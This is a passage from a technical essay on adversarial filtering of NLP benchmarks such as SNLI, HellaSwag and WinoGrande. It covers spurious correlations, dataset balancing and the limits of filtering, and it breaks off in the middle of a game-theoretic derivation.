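RoBERTa's accuracy on whole pairs falls each time a stronger adversary filters the data. Having less training data explains little of the drop, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% when trained on 92,000 randomly chosen items. But the stronger adversaries also removed more items, so the table doesn't separate the effect of a better filter from the effect of removing more data. The single-pass filter left as many items as the full RoBERTa run but lowered RoBERTa's accuracy only to 72.1%, about what it scored after the full AFLite run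 with BERT's embeddings. Filtering once instead of repeatedly therefore weakened the filter roughly as much as using the weaker network did.

The hypothesis-only row behaves differently. Most of its fall comes from the weakest adversary, and the step from BERT to RoBERTa lowers it by just one point while whole-pair accuracy drops by nearly nine. With three equally common labels chance would be 33%, so at 48.5% the best-known cue in NLI was still there after the strictest filtering. Before filtering, the hypothesis alone gave RoBERTa about 65% of its advantage over chance. Afterwards it gave about 52%. (If filtering made one label more common than the others, part of the remaining advantage is just that.)

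This makes sense because AFLite scores each pair as a whole. A pair whose hypothesis gives away the label can survive if something else about it leads the classifiers to the wrong label. So a low score for the kind of classifier AFLite uses does not guarantee a low score for a classifier given only part of each pair.

Le Bras and colleagues found the same pattern in two other datasets after filtering with RoBERTa. On MultiNLI, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.2% with the full input, and from 60.3% to 44.4% with only the hypothesis. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 77.7%. Without the question, it fell only from 63.9% to 59.4%, still above the roughly 50% expected by chance with two labels.

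The filter probably removed cues as well as easy items. People lost about 10 points on the filtered SNLI and RoBERTa lost 30, so the remaining items were somewhat harder for people and much harder for the model. A training experiment gives more direct evidence. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 182,000 SNLI items selected by a milder version of AFLite, then tested it on HANS, which includes items that a model will tend to get wrong if it relies on word overlap. On items that break the general overlap rule, it scored 94.1%, compared with 88.4% after training on all of SNLI and 56.6% after training on a random 182,000 items. On items that break a narrower version of the rule, the scores were 46.3%, 28.2% and 19.6%. These scores varied a good deal between training runs, and on two broader collections of test items the filtered data gave no clear gain over the full set. Still, deleting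 two thirds of the training data would hardly have helped against the overlap rule unless many of the deleted items had reinforced it.

### The climb to human level

The filtered benchmarks did not stay hard. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) took six benchmarks built with adversarial filtering or similar methods and compared the first scores on each with the best scores a year or two later.

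| Benchmark | Task | First score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | Choose what happens next in a video | 59% | 86% |
| HellaSwag | The same, plus how-to articles | 47% | 93% |
| WinoGrande | Choose which of two things a sentence refers to | 79% | 90% |
| αNLI | Choose the better explanation of two events | 69% | 92% |
| ReCoRD | Fill a gap in a statement about a news story | 47% | 94% |
| DROP | Answer questions that need counting or arithmetic | 47 | 88 |

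The DROP scores include partial credit. HellaSwag's later score comes from a model published in 2021, two years after the forecast of 100,000 GPU-years. The forecast had allowed for the possibility of better algorithms, which were developed in the meantime.

By the autumn of 2026, models could do well on these benchmarks without being trained on them. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that selects among given options instead of writing text. Given no examples, it scored 95.5% on HellaSwag, about the same as people, and 91.4% on WinoGrande, where the original human score was 94%.

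WinoGrande still separates models, which HellaSwag mostly does not. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, the open model Qwen3.8-27B scored 15.1 points below Jev on the same requests. In *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on a family of small language models, sixteen models that had completed only the general first stage of training scored between 61% and 71%, compared with 50% for guessing.

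Schwartz and Stanovsky describe an arms race in which designers filter datasets more aggressively and larger models then solve the new datasets by finding subtler correlations. Their table of scores fits this explanation, but the scores would look the same if the larger models had simply become better at the tasks. The models may also have memorised the questions, which have been public for years, because they train on text from the web. Distinguishing between these explanations requires experiments that alter the questions.

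### What the endings of HellaSwag give away

Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, repeated the ending-only test on HellaSwag with ten models, without training any of them on the dataset. They removed the question or replaced it with Latin filler text. With the question removed, the models chose the same answer as before 68% of the time on average, and every model scored well above chance.

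The 68% should be read with care, because a model that uses the question properly will often give the same answer without it. The right ending may also be the most sensible sentence on its own. The accuracies are more informative, and they show that the filter removed what BERT could detect but left many cues that stronger models could use. Two models with 32 billion parameters, tested on which ending they rated most probable, scored 84% and 87% with the question and 62% and 65% without it. After the correction for guessing, the endings alone were enough to answer about half of HellaSwag. These models did better without the question than BERT-Large had done with it in 2019, and unlike BERT-Large, they had not been trained on the wrong endings.

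But the question also mattered. In the same figures, each of the two models got 23% or 24% of the items right only when it could see the question, and 1% or 2% right only when it could not. The extra correct answers came from relating the question to the ending, whether by common sense or by something cruder, such as matching vocabulary.

To see what was wrong with the endings, Chizhov and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, annotate all 10,042 questions in the validation set, the public split that most people use for testing. On a sample, its judgements agreed reasonably well with human ones. Gemini found grammatical errors or typos among the wrong options in 68.6% of the questions, but in only 24.1% of the right answers. In 85.1% of questions, at least one wrong option contained something utterly implausible, such as advice to choose "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats".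 A capable model can distinguish the right answers, which people wrote, from the wrong ones, which a 2018 text generator produced.

It is debatable whether to call this a statistical cue. HellaSwag was designed to have wrong endings that people would recognise as nonsense, and recognising nonsense takes some knowledge of the world. But it doesn't require working out what follows from a particular situation, which is the ability HellaSwag is supposed to test.

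The paper also found that the small model Llama 3.2 1B scored 72% when the right ending was the longest and 59% otherwise, but length is probably not a cue to the right answer. The right ending is the longest in only 23% of the questions, slightly less than chance, so a preference for long endings would not raise the overall score. The difference comes from the scoring method, which compares the average probability of the words and tends to favour longer texts.

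### Memory, and training on wrong answers

Chizhov and colleagues argue that memorised test items are not the main explanation for these results. Models kept their wrong answers as well as their right ones when the question was removed, and a model that had memorised the answer key would not have so many wrong answers. They also checked whether questions with unchanged answers were more likely to have a close match in HellaSwag's training split, and found no significant difference. They accept that they cannot rule out memorisation in models whose training data is secret.

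A model could also remember the source of the questions without ever having seen the benchmark. In the larger part of HellaSwag, the right endings are passages from WikiHow, a public website, while the wrong ones appear only in the benchmark. An experiment in *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, makes this a real concern. A hundred extra training steps on website extracts corresponding to HellaSwag's training split raised accuracy on the validation questions to 89.6% for Gemini Pro and 96.0% for Gemini Ultra. Because the extracts came from the training split, the models probably got better at recognising real text from those sources rather than remembering the answers to particular validation questions.

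Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, obtained a similar jump by using wrong answers. They trained one copy of a language model, Mistral 7B, on HellaSwag's right endings and another on its wrong endings, then chose the ending that the first copy found most probable relative to the second. The model scored 83.2% before this training, 84.7% after training on right endings alone, and 96.3% when the two copies were compared. Hamdan and Yuret think the wrong answers helped the model use knowledge it already had. The method also raised the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 60% to 81%, which supports their view because wrong answers to a few hundred science questions can't have taught the model much science.

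A simpler explanation for the HellaSwag gain is that comparing the two copies detects machine-written text. One copy was trained on thousands of endings from a single 2018 text generator, which is ample data for learning that generator's style, and the other was trained on human endings. Running both copies on endings without their questions would show how much of the 13-point gain comes from style, but the paper reports no such test.

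Errors in the benchmark also affect scores this high. Gemini 2.5 Flash annotated 8.0% of HellaSwag questions as having more than one correct option and 1.1% as having the wrong official answer. Someone who chose randomly between two equally good endings and otherwise answered perfectly would score about 95%. The calculation is rough, but it means that scoring 96% instead of 95% is poor evidence of better common sense.

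### Rewriting WinoGrande

WinoGrande's options are names or short noun phrases that occur in the sentence, so it has no machine-written answers that could reveal which option is correct. When Chizhov and colleagues removed the sentence, the accuracy of the model Gemma 3 12B fell from 58.9% to 49.8%, which is chance. They count this in WinoGrande's favour, but the result was almost inevitable, because two nouns alone contain almost no information about which one a missing sentence refers to. Removing the sentence also removes the cues that AFLite looked for in WinoGrande, such as a positive word that matches a character's liking for something.

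A better way to look for these biases is to reword each sentence without changing its meaning. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) did this in *WinoWhat* for the 1,267 WinoGrande validation questions, using language models to propose paraphrases and checking them by hand. Each WinoGrande sentence has a blank to fill, and every paraphrase puts the blank at the end. All ten models in their main comparison scored 6 to 12 points lower on the paraphrases. The best model, Llama 2 70B, fell from 78% to 70%.

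Memorisation might explain such a fall, so Gevers and colleagues searched the training data of two model families whose data was public. They found no WinoGrande validation questions in the Pythia data, yet the largest Pythia model still dropped from 63% to 52%, so memorisation cannot explain its fall. The training data for the first Llama models contained 22 of the questions. The models did not do significantly better on those, although 22 questions are too few to detect anything but a large effect.

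They also paraphrased 100 questions from the original Winograd Schema Challenge, much of which is in common training data, and 100 from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers are private. Llama 2 70B's score fell by 22 points on the original challenge and by 9 on WinoGrande. The samples are small, so each figure could be off by several points, but the difference is what one would expect if memorization had inflated scores on the original challenge far more than on WinoGrande.

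The remaining explanation seems to be cues in the original wording, and Gevers and colleagues suggest that WinoGrande's filtering may no longer work against large language models. However, they changed the scoring as well as the wording. The usual method puts each option in the blank and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the words that follow. With the blank at the end, no words follow, so they compared the probabilities of the options themselves. This can favour whichever name or noun is more common in general. They consider their method the better measure of the ability being tested, but acknowledge that it could explain the drop. Scoring the same sentences both ways, where the wording allows it, would show how much of the drop comes from the scoring method.

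There is strong evidence that BERT's success on SWAG came largely from cues, because its score held up without the context and collapsed on new questions. HellaSwag scores reflect both the quality of the endings and some use of the question, and familiarity with the source text may raise them. The case against WinoGrande is weaker because nobody has shown that its high scores come from cues, and Jev's 91.4% may well reflect real ability. Crediting a model only when it answers both twins correctly would test that ability harder, at least for the questions whose twin AFLite kept.

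## Can a dataset lose every cue and keep something to learn?

Every filter described so far left some cues behind, perhaps because the adversaries were too weak. But Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing a dataset too little leaves cues in it, while balancing it too thoroughly leaves nothing to learn. They treat filtering as a kind of balancing, because an adversary that kept getting stronger and kept deleting whatever it could predict would eventually leave only items with no statistical signal. How far this argument holds depends on what counts as a cue.

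### Three definitions of a spurious correlation

In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if neither causes the other, for example because it arose by chance or because a third thing causes both. NLP researchers use the term more loosely. Schwartz and Stanovsky distinguish three definitions, which they call ingenuine, ungeneralizable and every-word.

A correlation is not genuine if there is no apparent reason for it. In SNLI, "sleeping" correlates with the contradiction label only because crowdworkers found it an easy way to write a false caption. People can reasonably disagree about whether the correlation for "not" is genuine, since negating a sentence is one way to contradict it.

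A correlation is ungeneralizable if it holds in some data but fails in new contexts. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation words correlate with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text produced under more natural conditions. By this definition, the correlation between "not" and contradiction is spurious. But someone still has to decide which new contexts matter and how badly a correlation must fail in them to count as spurious.

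Under the every-word definition, any correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, including the one between "amazing" and positive film reviews.

These definitions set very different targets. A designer could plausibly remove the ingenuine correlations that people recognise, but could remove the ungeneralizable ones only for a stated range of contexts. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that no correlation holds in every possible dataset, so requiring complete generality would make every correlation spurious. The every-word definition requires exact balance for the whole vocabulary.

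Bell and Wang also surveyed 287 machine learning papers to see which meaning researchers use. Researchers were concerned with whether a correlation generalises in 44% of the papers, and with whether it is relevant to the task in 36%. They mentioned social or ethical harm in 28% and considered whether a person would use the correlation in 18%. Some papers fell into several groups. Only 12 papers, or 4%, used a causal definition. Two teams that both report removing spurious correlations may therefore have removed different things.

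### Why a single word should predict nothing

In *Competency Problems* (2021), Gardner, Merrill and colleagues argued for the every-word definition. A word's contribution to a sentence depends on the other words. "Amazing" can follow "not" or be sarcastic, so a competent reader never decides a review's sentiment from that word alone. If a program can do so and score well, its score partly reflects how often people use "amazing" as praise.

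They call a task a competency problem if no single feature, taken alone, gives any information about the label:

p(*y* | *xᵢ*) = 1/|*Y*| for every feature *xᵢ* and every label *y*.

Here *xᵢ* usually stands for the presence of a word, and |*Y*| is the number of labels. A dataset that meets the condition is balanced for every word.

Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is more common in positive reviews and that a company sorting reviews should use that fact. But they hold that if a benchmark is meant to test understanding, a program must not be able to find the answer without working out how the words combine.

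### How a slight preference becomes a cue

People do not write balanced data, and Gardner and colleagues used a simple model to show the consequences. In the model, two labels are equally common, and a writer draws drafts from a perfectly balanced source. When a draft combines a certain word with a label that seems wrong for it, such as "amazing" in a negative review, the writer discards the draft with probability *r* and draws another. The writer keeps all other drafts.

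Let *f* be the share of drafts that contain the word. Half of these, *f*/2, have the label that suits the word. The writer discards a draft with probability *f r*/2 and then faces the same chances again. So the probability *P* of ending with an item that has both the word and the suitable label satisfies

*P* = *f*/2 + (*f r*/2)·*P*, which gives *P* = *f*/(2 − *f r*).

The probability *Q* of ending with an item that contains the word, whatever its label, satisfies

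*Q* = *f*/2 + (*f*/2)(1 − *r*) + (*f r*/2)·*Q*, which gives *Q* = *f*(2 − *r*)/(2 − *f r*).

Dividing *P* by *Q* gives the probability of the suitable label in items that contain the word:

p(label | word) = 1/(2 − *r*).

The frequency *f* cancels out, so the bias is the same for rare words and common ones. For example, suppose 200 drafts contain the word, 100 with each label. With *r* = 0.1, the writer discards 10 of the unsuitable ones, which leaves 100 against 90, so the favored label's share is 100/190, or about 0.526. Gardner and colleagues claim only that many kinds of human bias have roughly this outcome, not that people write this way.

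Whether an auditor can detect the bias depends on how often the word occurs. The standard test computes

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*),

where *p̂* is the observed share of the word's occurrences that have the label, *p*₀ is the share expected under balance and *n* is the number of occurrences. With two labels, *p*₀ is 0.5. A one-sided test at the 5% level reports a cue when *z* exceeds 1.645. Setting *p̂* to 1/(2 − *r*) and solving for *n* gives *n* = (1.645·(2 − *r*)/*r*)².

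| Chance of discarding, *r* | Probability of the label | Occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | about 24 |
| 0.1 | 0.526 | about 980 |
| 0.01 | 0.503 | about 107,000 |

With these numbers of occurrences, the expected share only just reaches the threshold, so the test would detect the cue about half the time. For *r* = 0.1, detecting the cue 90% of the time takes about 3,100 occurrences.

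Larger datasets therefore reveal more cues, even when the writers' habits stay the same. Collecting more data in the same way does not reduce the bias. But a cue that is easier to detect is not more useful to a classifier, and a word that points to the right label 52.6% of the time is nearly useless alone. The risk is that a classifier can combine many such words. If a text contained nine of them and their biases were independent, choosing the label that most of them point to would be right about 56% of the time.

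### Testing every word in SNLI

Gardner and colleagues ran this test on all 28,000 words in SNLI, with *p*₀ set to one third because the dataset has three labels. At a 1% significance level, about 280 words would look like cues by chance, so they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1% by the number of words. This raises the required *z* to about 5. A word that occurs 100 times counts as a cue only if more than 57% of its occurrences have the same label, while 36% is enough for a word that occurs 10,000 times.

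They found very many cues even by this strict standard. Pointwise mutual information, which Gururangan and colleagues had used, mostly picks out words with an extreme bias, such as "nobody". The new test also picked out very common words with a slight bias. The words with the strongest evidence of bias toward the neutral label were "for" and "to", which fits the workers' habit of adding a purpose to the caption. "There" and "near" were among the words with the strongest evidence of bias toward entailment.

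Models learn these slight biases too. For each label, Gardner and colleagues took the 50 words with the highest *z* and the 50 with the lowest. They gave each word alone to an ALBERT model (a relative of BERT) trained on SNLI, leaving the rest of the premise and hypothesis empty. On average, the model gave the label a higher probability for high-*z* words than for low-*z* words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, an NLI dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points with a RoBERTa model. One-word inputs are unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge, so the experiment measures a model's starting assumption about a word rather than how it treats the word in a sentence.

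Some designers now apply the same test to new benchmarks. Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025) built *ToMATO*, a set of multiple-choice questions about what the characters in a conversation think, want and feel. They sampled the wrong options from the same character's other thoughts, because wrong options written for the purpose often differ in style from the right ones. In *ToMATO*, 1.16% of the words in the options were biased, compared with 3.34% to 6.04% in three similar benchmarks. This comparison is rough because the percentage depends on how many rare words a benchmark contains. A word that occurs only once in the *ToMATO* options can never reach the cut-off for counting as biased.

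*ToMATO* also shows that a word-by-word test can miss a cue. A program that chose the option sharing the most words with the question scored 36.8%, where guessing would score 25%. That advantage comes from a relation between the question and the option, not from any single word.

### Restoring the balance

Gardner and colleagues used their model to study local edits, in which someone changes a few words of an existing item and then decides its new label. They proved, under strong independence assumptions, that the edited items are balanced for a given word in only three cases: the original items were already balanced, the editors add the word to every text that lacks it, or the edits change the label exactly half the time. Only the last is practical. It works because both labels are then equally likely after an edit, whatever the old label was.

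If every edit changes the label, the words the editor leaves alone become cues for the opposite label. In the model, with *r* = 0.1, a word that appeared with a label 52.6% of the time would appear with it 47.4% of the time in the edited items. Gururangan and colleagues predicted the same kind of reversal from deleting contradictions that contain "no".

Two edited datasets fit the prediction. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, 43% of the edits involving the median word changed the label, and almost no word in the edited questions was a detectable cue. In a set of IMDb film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews were about as biased as the originals. Editors choose words because they matter to the label, which breaks the independence assumptions. Gardner and colleagues therefore offer the result as a guideline rather than a guarantee.

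They also examined filtering, using SNLI items that dataset cartography had classed as ambiguous because a model's confidence in the official answer fluctuated during training. These items had far fewer biased words than a random sample of the same size, including fewer common words with slight biases. The random sample, which contained 24% of the training data, also showed far fewer cues than full SNLI. The same workers had written it under the same instructions, so its cues were as strong as before, but the smaller sample made them harder to detect. A designer who deletes three quarters of a dataset and then finds fewer significant cues should therefore compare the result with a random deletion of the same size.

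Gardner and colleagues still find deletion unsatisfying, because it throws away a whole item to correct the bias of one word. For a word as biased as "nobody", deletion could remove nearly every example and leave a model no chance to learn the word. Hiring more writers helps if their habits differ, but not if those habits come from shared instructions.

### Too little balance and too much

Suppose a designer did balance every word. Schwartz and Stanovsky show with a tiny training set why this is not enough.

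| Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can memorise all four pairs of words and get every item right without learning what "not" means. Tested on "not very good", it would find the familiar pair "very good" and answer "positive". Tested on "good" alone, it would have no pair to match and would have to guess. Schwartz and Stanovsky conclude that pairs need balancing too, and then longer combinations, since a phrase like "worst day ever" can be a cue just as a word can.

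But balancing combinations removes information that a model needs. Their example is the XOR function, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. In the left half of the table below, neither input alone predicts the label, so a model has to learn from the pair. The right half repeats each pair with a marker in front and the opposite label.

| Input | Label | Added input | Label |
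|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | * 0 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | * 0 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | * 1 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | * 1 1 | 1 |

With all eight rows, every pair occurs with both labels, but a model that considers the marker and both inputs together can still find the rule, because the marker always reverses the answer. Schwartz and Stanovsky's claim that no model could learn the function any more is therefore slightly too strong. But if the same step is repeated for combinations of three symbols, then four, and so on up to the length of the longest text, no combination of words gives any information about the label, so there is nothing to learn.

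Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether a dataset between these extremes could have no spurious correlations but still enough signal to learn from, and whether any balancing algorithm could produce one.

Balancing a dataset across every combination of words would require each complete text to appear equally often with every label, because a complete text is itself a combination of words. The same review would have to be labeled "positive" in one item and "negative" in another, and one of those labels would be wrong. A dataset with consistent, correct labels therefore cannot be balanced across every combination. Designers do not need to remove every predictive combination, but they do need to decide which ones count as cues.

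The word pairs in the sentiment example show how hard that is. Recognising that "not good" is negative takes the kind of composition that Gardner and colleagues regard as understanding, but a model that had memorised the pair would give the same answer as one that understands negation. Schwartz and Stanovsky respond that even a model that understands negation will fail on some texts if it cannot recognise sarcasm, so its whole reasoning process can count as spurious. But if everything short of perfect understanding is a spurious correlation, the term no longer distinguishes a shortcut from an incomplete skill.

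### Defaults worth keeping

Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that designers should want a fully balanced dataset even if they could build one. Speakers leave most of the context unsaid, and listeners fill it in with what is usually true. Someone who hears "who is the president of the U.S.?" assumes the question is about today, although the answer would differ in a conversation about 2019 or about the television series *The West Wing*. Listeners also expect people to be happy when they receive a gift and elephants to be taller than zebras. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, but a reader without them would understand very little.

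A dataset in which gifts please people only half the time would discourage a model from learning that they usually do. Schwartz and Stanovsky prefer to keep such correlations and teach models to recognise when the context overrides them. They make an exception for social stereotypes, such as those linking professions to gender, which they want models to unlearn.

The objection is strongest for training data. In a test set, an equal number of pleased and displeased recipients could be useful, because a model would have to read the rest of the story to tell them apart. Those items would not measure whether the model knows the default, so a designer who wants to test common sense would need others. AFLite does not distinguish between these two kinds of item, and the monkey question it deleted from WinoGrande may have been a fair test of a default.

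### Which correlations are worth removing?

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, separates two properties that the every-word definition treats as one. A word is informative if it helps predict the label in the data. A label is invariant to a word if changing the word would not change the correct label. Eisenstein uses a toy language of sentences such as "the pizza was delicious" to show that neither property determines the other.

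Suppose the reviewers like pizza more than sushi. Positive pizza sentences and negative sushi sentences each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the other two combinations each have (1 − α)/4. With α = 0.2, 60% of the pizza sentences are positive, so the word "pizza" helps predict sentiment. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes whether a sentence is positive. A model that relies on "pizza" will do worse on sentences from reviewers with different tastes.

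"Delicious" is also informative because it helps to make the sentence positive. Suppose that one sentence in ten uses a negation, such as "wasn't disappointing", and that negation is equally common in positive and negative sentences. Favourable adjectives then appear in a positive sentence 90% of the time. To make both the adjectives and the negations uninformative, half of all sentences would need a negation, as in the four-phrase example above. A larger grammar would add more such conditions, so Eisenstein concludes that complete balance would be extremely rare in real language.

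Even in a perfectly balanced dataset, changing "good" to "bad" would reverse the sentiment, so a word that doesn't correlate with the label may still be relevant to it. Eisenstein recommends that dataset designers focus on words that are informative about the label even though changing them would not change the correct label, such as actors' names in film reviews. Identifying these words requires knowledge of the task, because "pizza" and "delicious" look alike in word counts.

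This is a more realistic target than balancing the whole vocabulary, and a good reply to the claim that all single-word correlations are equally bad. It has two weaknesses as a plan for removing every cue. A list based on domain knowledge contains only the cues somebody has thought of, and the best-known cue in NLI, negation, does not fit the description because changing "not" usually changes the answer. Eisenstein concedes that neither property explains why researchers object to the correlation with negation but accept the one with adjectives.

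Joshi, Pan and He (2022) address that gap with two measures in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature changed. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an item with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. "Not" in an NLI contradiction has high necessity and low sufficiency, so a good model must use it together with other features.

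Experiments with RoBERTa suggest that balancing works well only for irrelevant features. The model was trained on MultiNLI pairs with high word overlap and equally common labels, so overlap gave no information about the label. It still did badly on pairs with low overlap, especially entailments, probably because those require different knowledge. In the same kind of test with an irrelevant feature, "!!" at the end of the hypothesis, accuracy hardly varied. Trying to erase overlap from a model's internal representations also caused a large drop in accuracy, while trying to erase the punctuation did not.

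### What partial filtering achieves

Filtering can still help, and Schwartz and Stanovsky say explicitly that balancing can remove some cues and improve generalisation. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022), Wu, Gardner and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this. They listed features that should not predict an NLI label, including single words, word pairs, hypothesis length, word overlap and the guesses of a hypothesis-only model. Their filter builds a new dataset batch by batch, recalculating the *z* scores as it goes and rejecting any item with a feature that is currently among the strongest cues for its label.

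The filter rejected about 85% of the items from a text generator trained on SNLI. Wu and colleagues therefore retrained the generator to avoid the cues and combined its filtered output with filtered SNLI. BERT trained on the combined data scored 82.8% on the hard SNLI items, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, compared with 80.3% after training on the original SNLI. Its score on the whole SNLI test set fell from 90.5% to 88.1%, as one would expect if it had stopped using some cues that still help on that test set. With MultiNLI, the same procedure raised BERT's score on HANS from 54.4% to 67.7%.

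The combined SNLI training set was about 70% larger than the original, so extra data may explain part of these gains. Stronger models also gained less. When Wu and colleagues added filtered items to all of MultiNLI, BERT gained 8 points on HANS and the larger version of RoBERTa gained 3. Not all of the difficulty of HANS comes from the overlap cue, because it also includes sentence structures that are rare in MultiNLI. Joshi and colleagues found that RoBERTa got 93.6% of the MultiNLI items right where overlap is misleading, but only 56.2% of such items in HANS.

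Reif and Schwartz (2023) raise a different objection in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, which is that filtering leaves subtle cues in the training set but makes it hard to see whether a model has learned to overcome them. They recommend strengthening the cues in the training set and testing models on items that contradict them. To find such items in MultiNLI, they grouped similar items and picked those whose label differed from the most common label in their group.

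RoBERTa scored 71.9% on these exceptions after training on all of MultiNLI, and 50.5% after training without them. Filtering the remaining training data for ambiguous items raised the score only to 51.4%. Putting back a fifth of the exceptions closed about half the gap. Filtering can increase the proportion of counterexamples in a dataset, but it cannot add any that are missing.

### A test set does not have to teach

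The dilemma assumes that a model must learn the task from the dataset. That assumption is reasonable for large training sets, which are Schwartz and Stanovsky's main concern. But a test set has to separate those who can do the task from those who cannot, and it can do that even if a model can learn nothing from it.

A dataset could consist of a thousand true-or-false statements on unrelated subjects, half of them false and all written in the same style. Two examples are "Brasília is the capital of Brazil" and "a spider has six legs". A classifier with no prior knowledge, trained on 999 of the statements, would learn nothing that helped with the last. A well-informed person could still answer every one, so the dataset would be a good test of knowledge despite having no internal signal to learn.

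A test set can lose everything a classifier could learn from it and still be worth using. Schwartz and Stanovsky similarly suggest that designers build large test sets instead of large training sets, and that researchers use them to evaluate models that have seen few or no examples of the task.

Unrelated facts are an easy case. Inference and sentiment, however, follow general rules, so a capable learner can learn how negation behaves from some items and apply it to the rest. To reduce such a learner to chance, a filter would have to delete the items that illustrate the rule as well as those that contain cues. Whether it does so depends on the classifier family it uses.

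A test set can still contain cues even if models can learn nothing from it, because models already know about style as well as facts from other data. Tests on HellaSwag in which models see only the endings suggest this. An adversary that learns only from the dataset can miss a cue that a language model has learned elsewhere.

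## Does the filtering cycle have a fixed point?

A fixed point is a dataset that another round of filtering would leave unchanged. Whether filtering can reach one depends on what the fixed point has to guarantee. A loop that only deletes items always stops eventually, and a designer can completely remove a single known cue. Some datasets contain a subset on which a family of classifiers does no better than guessing. But if the questions are answerable, some possible classifier will do better than chance.

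### What stopping guarantees

AFLite has to stop because it only deletes items. Each round removes *k* items or ends the run, so a dataset of |*D*| items with a minimum size of *n* allows about (|*D*| − *n*)/*k* rounds, or about 74 with WinoGrande's settings.

The guarantee depends on why the loop stopped. If the dataset has shrunk to its minimum size, any number of the remaining items may still score above the threshold τ. If fewer than *k* items reached the threshold, then every survivor scored below it, but those scores came from classifiers that could still learn from the items AFLite then deleted. Le Bras and colleagues' algorithm does not rescore the survivors, so it would not detect a cue that the last deletions created. A designer can check by running one more round. If that round deletes nothing, the dataset is a fixed point for those features, that classifier family and that threshold.

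Even then, the guarantee is modest. The family's expected held-out accuracy equals the average predictability score, which must be below τ at a fixed point. With τ = 0.75 and two possible answers, linear classifiers could still be right nearly three quarters of the time.

Luck also affects which items reach the threshold. Suppose no cue is left and the classifiers guess independently on every item. An item with 12 held-out predictions would still reach 0.75 about 7% of the time, so nearly 900 of 12,000 items would look predictable in one round. With 50 predictions per item, about two would. A run with few splits can therefore keep deleting items after the last cue is gone.

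The HellaSwag loop replaces wrong endings instead of deleting items, so nothing forces it to stop. Zellers and colleagues had to use BERT's accuracy to decide when to end it. In some rounds BERT learned nothing and its accuracy stayed at about 25%, and they made no replacements in those rounds. A designer who mistook a failed training run like this for a sign that the dataset was clean would stop too early.

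### Removing one known cue exactly

A designer who knows which cue to remove can do much better than this. For the hypothesis "The man is outdoors", the designer can write three premises: a man repairs a bicycle on the pavement (entailment), in an unnamed place (neutral), or in his kitchen (contradiction). A program that sees only the hypothesis must give the same answer all three times, so it is right exactly once. If every hypothesis in the dataset appears equally often with each label, every hypothesis-only rule scores exactly one third on the whole set, however much computing power or outside knowledge it uses.

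SNLI's premises already have nearly this kind of balance, because workers wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, trained four language models on the premises alone and found that the premises did not help predict the label.

Exact balance has a trap, which appears when the designer splits the data. Suppose there are two labels and every hypothesis occurs twice, once with each. If a random 80% of the items go into the training split, a test item has its twin there about 80% of the time. A program can then look up the twin's label and give the opposite one. It is right on all of those items and on half of the others, which makes

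0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%.

A program that gives each repeated hypothesis its earlier label would score 10%. But any hypothesis-only rule chosen without looking at the labels scores exactly 50% on the full set, so the cue comes entirely from the split.

Keeping twins in the same split solves this problem. Every hypothesis-only rule then scores exactly 50% on the test split too, regardless of the training data. SNLI keeps items that share a premise in the same split. AFLite splits items at random and would separate twins. If its classifiers predict that a repeated hypothesis has the same label as before, both twins get low predictability scores, and the filter keeps them even though each twin's label can be inferred from the other's.

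Exact balancing only works on cues that somebody has named. Balancing the hypotheses does nothing about word overlap between premise and hypothesis, for example.

### Can a whole family be held at chance?

A filter is meant to catch cues that nobody has named, so it must work against a whole family of classifiers at once. For two labels, a result from game theory describes exactly when this is possible, provided the designer can weight items differently rather than only keep or delete them.

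Let the labels be +1 and −1. Item *xᵢ* has the official label *yᵢ*, and a classifier *h* gives it the label *h*(*xᵢ*). The weights *wᵢ* are not negative and add up to 1. The edge of a classifier is

edge(*h*, *w*) = Σ *wᵢ* *yᵢ* *h*(*xᵢ*),

the weighted share of items it gets right minus the weighted share it gets wrong. An edge of zero means 50% accuracy. Assume also that the family is closed under negation, which means that for every classifier it contains the one that always gives the opposite answer.

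Now treat filtering as a game. The designer picks weights to make the edge small, and the adversary picks a classifier to make it large. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in such a game it makes no difference who commits first, as long as both players may mix their options. The designer mixes items by weighting them, and the adversary mixes classifiers by letting them vote with weights *p*(*h*) that add up to 1. So

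min over *w* of max over *h* of edge(*h*, *w*) = max over *p* of min over *i* of *yᵢ* Σ *p*(*h*) *h*(*xᵢ*).

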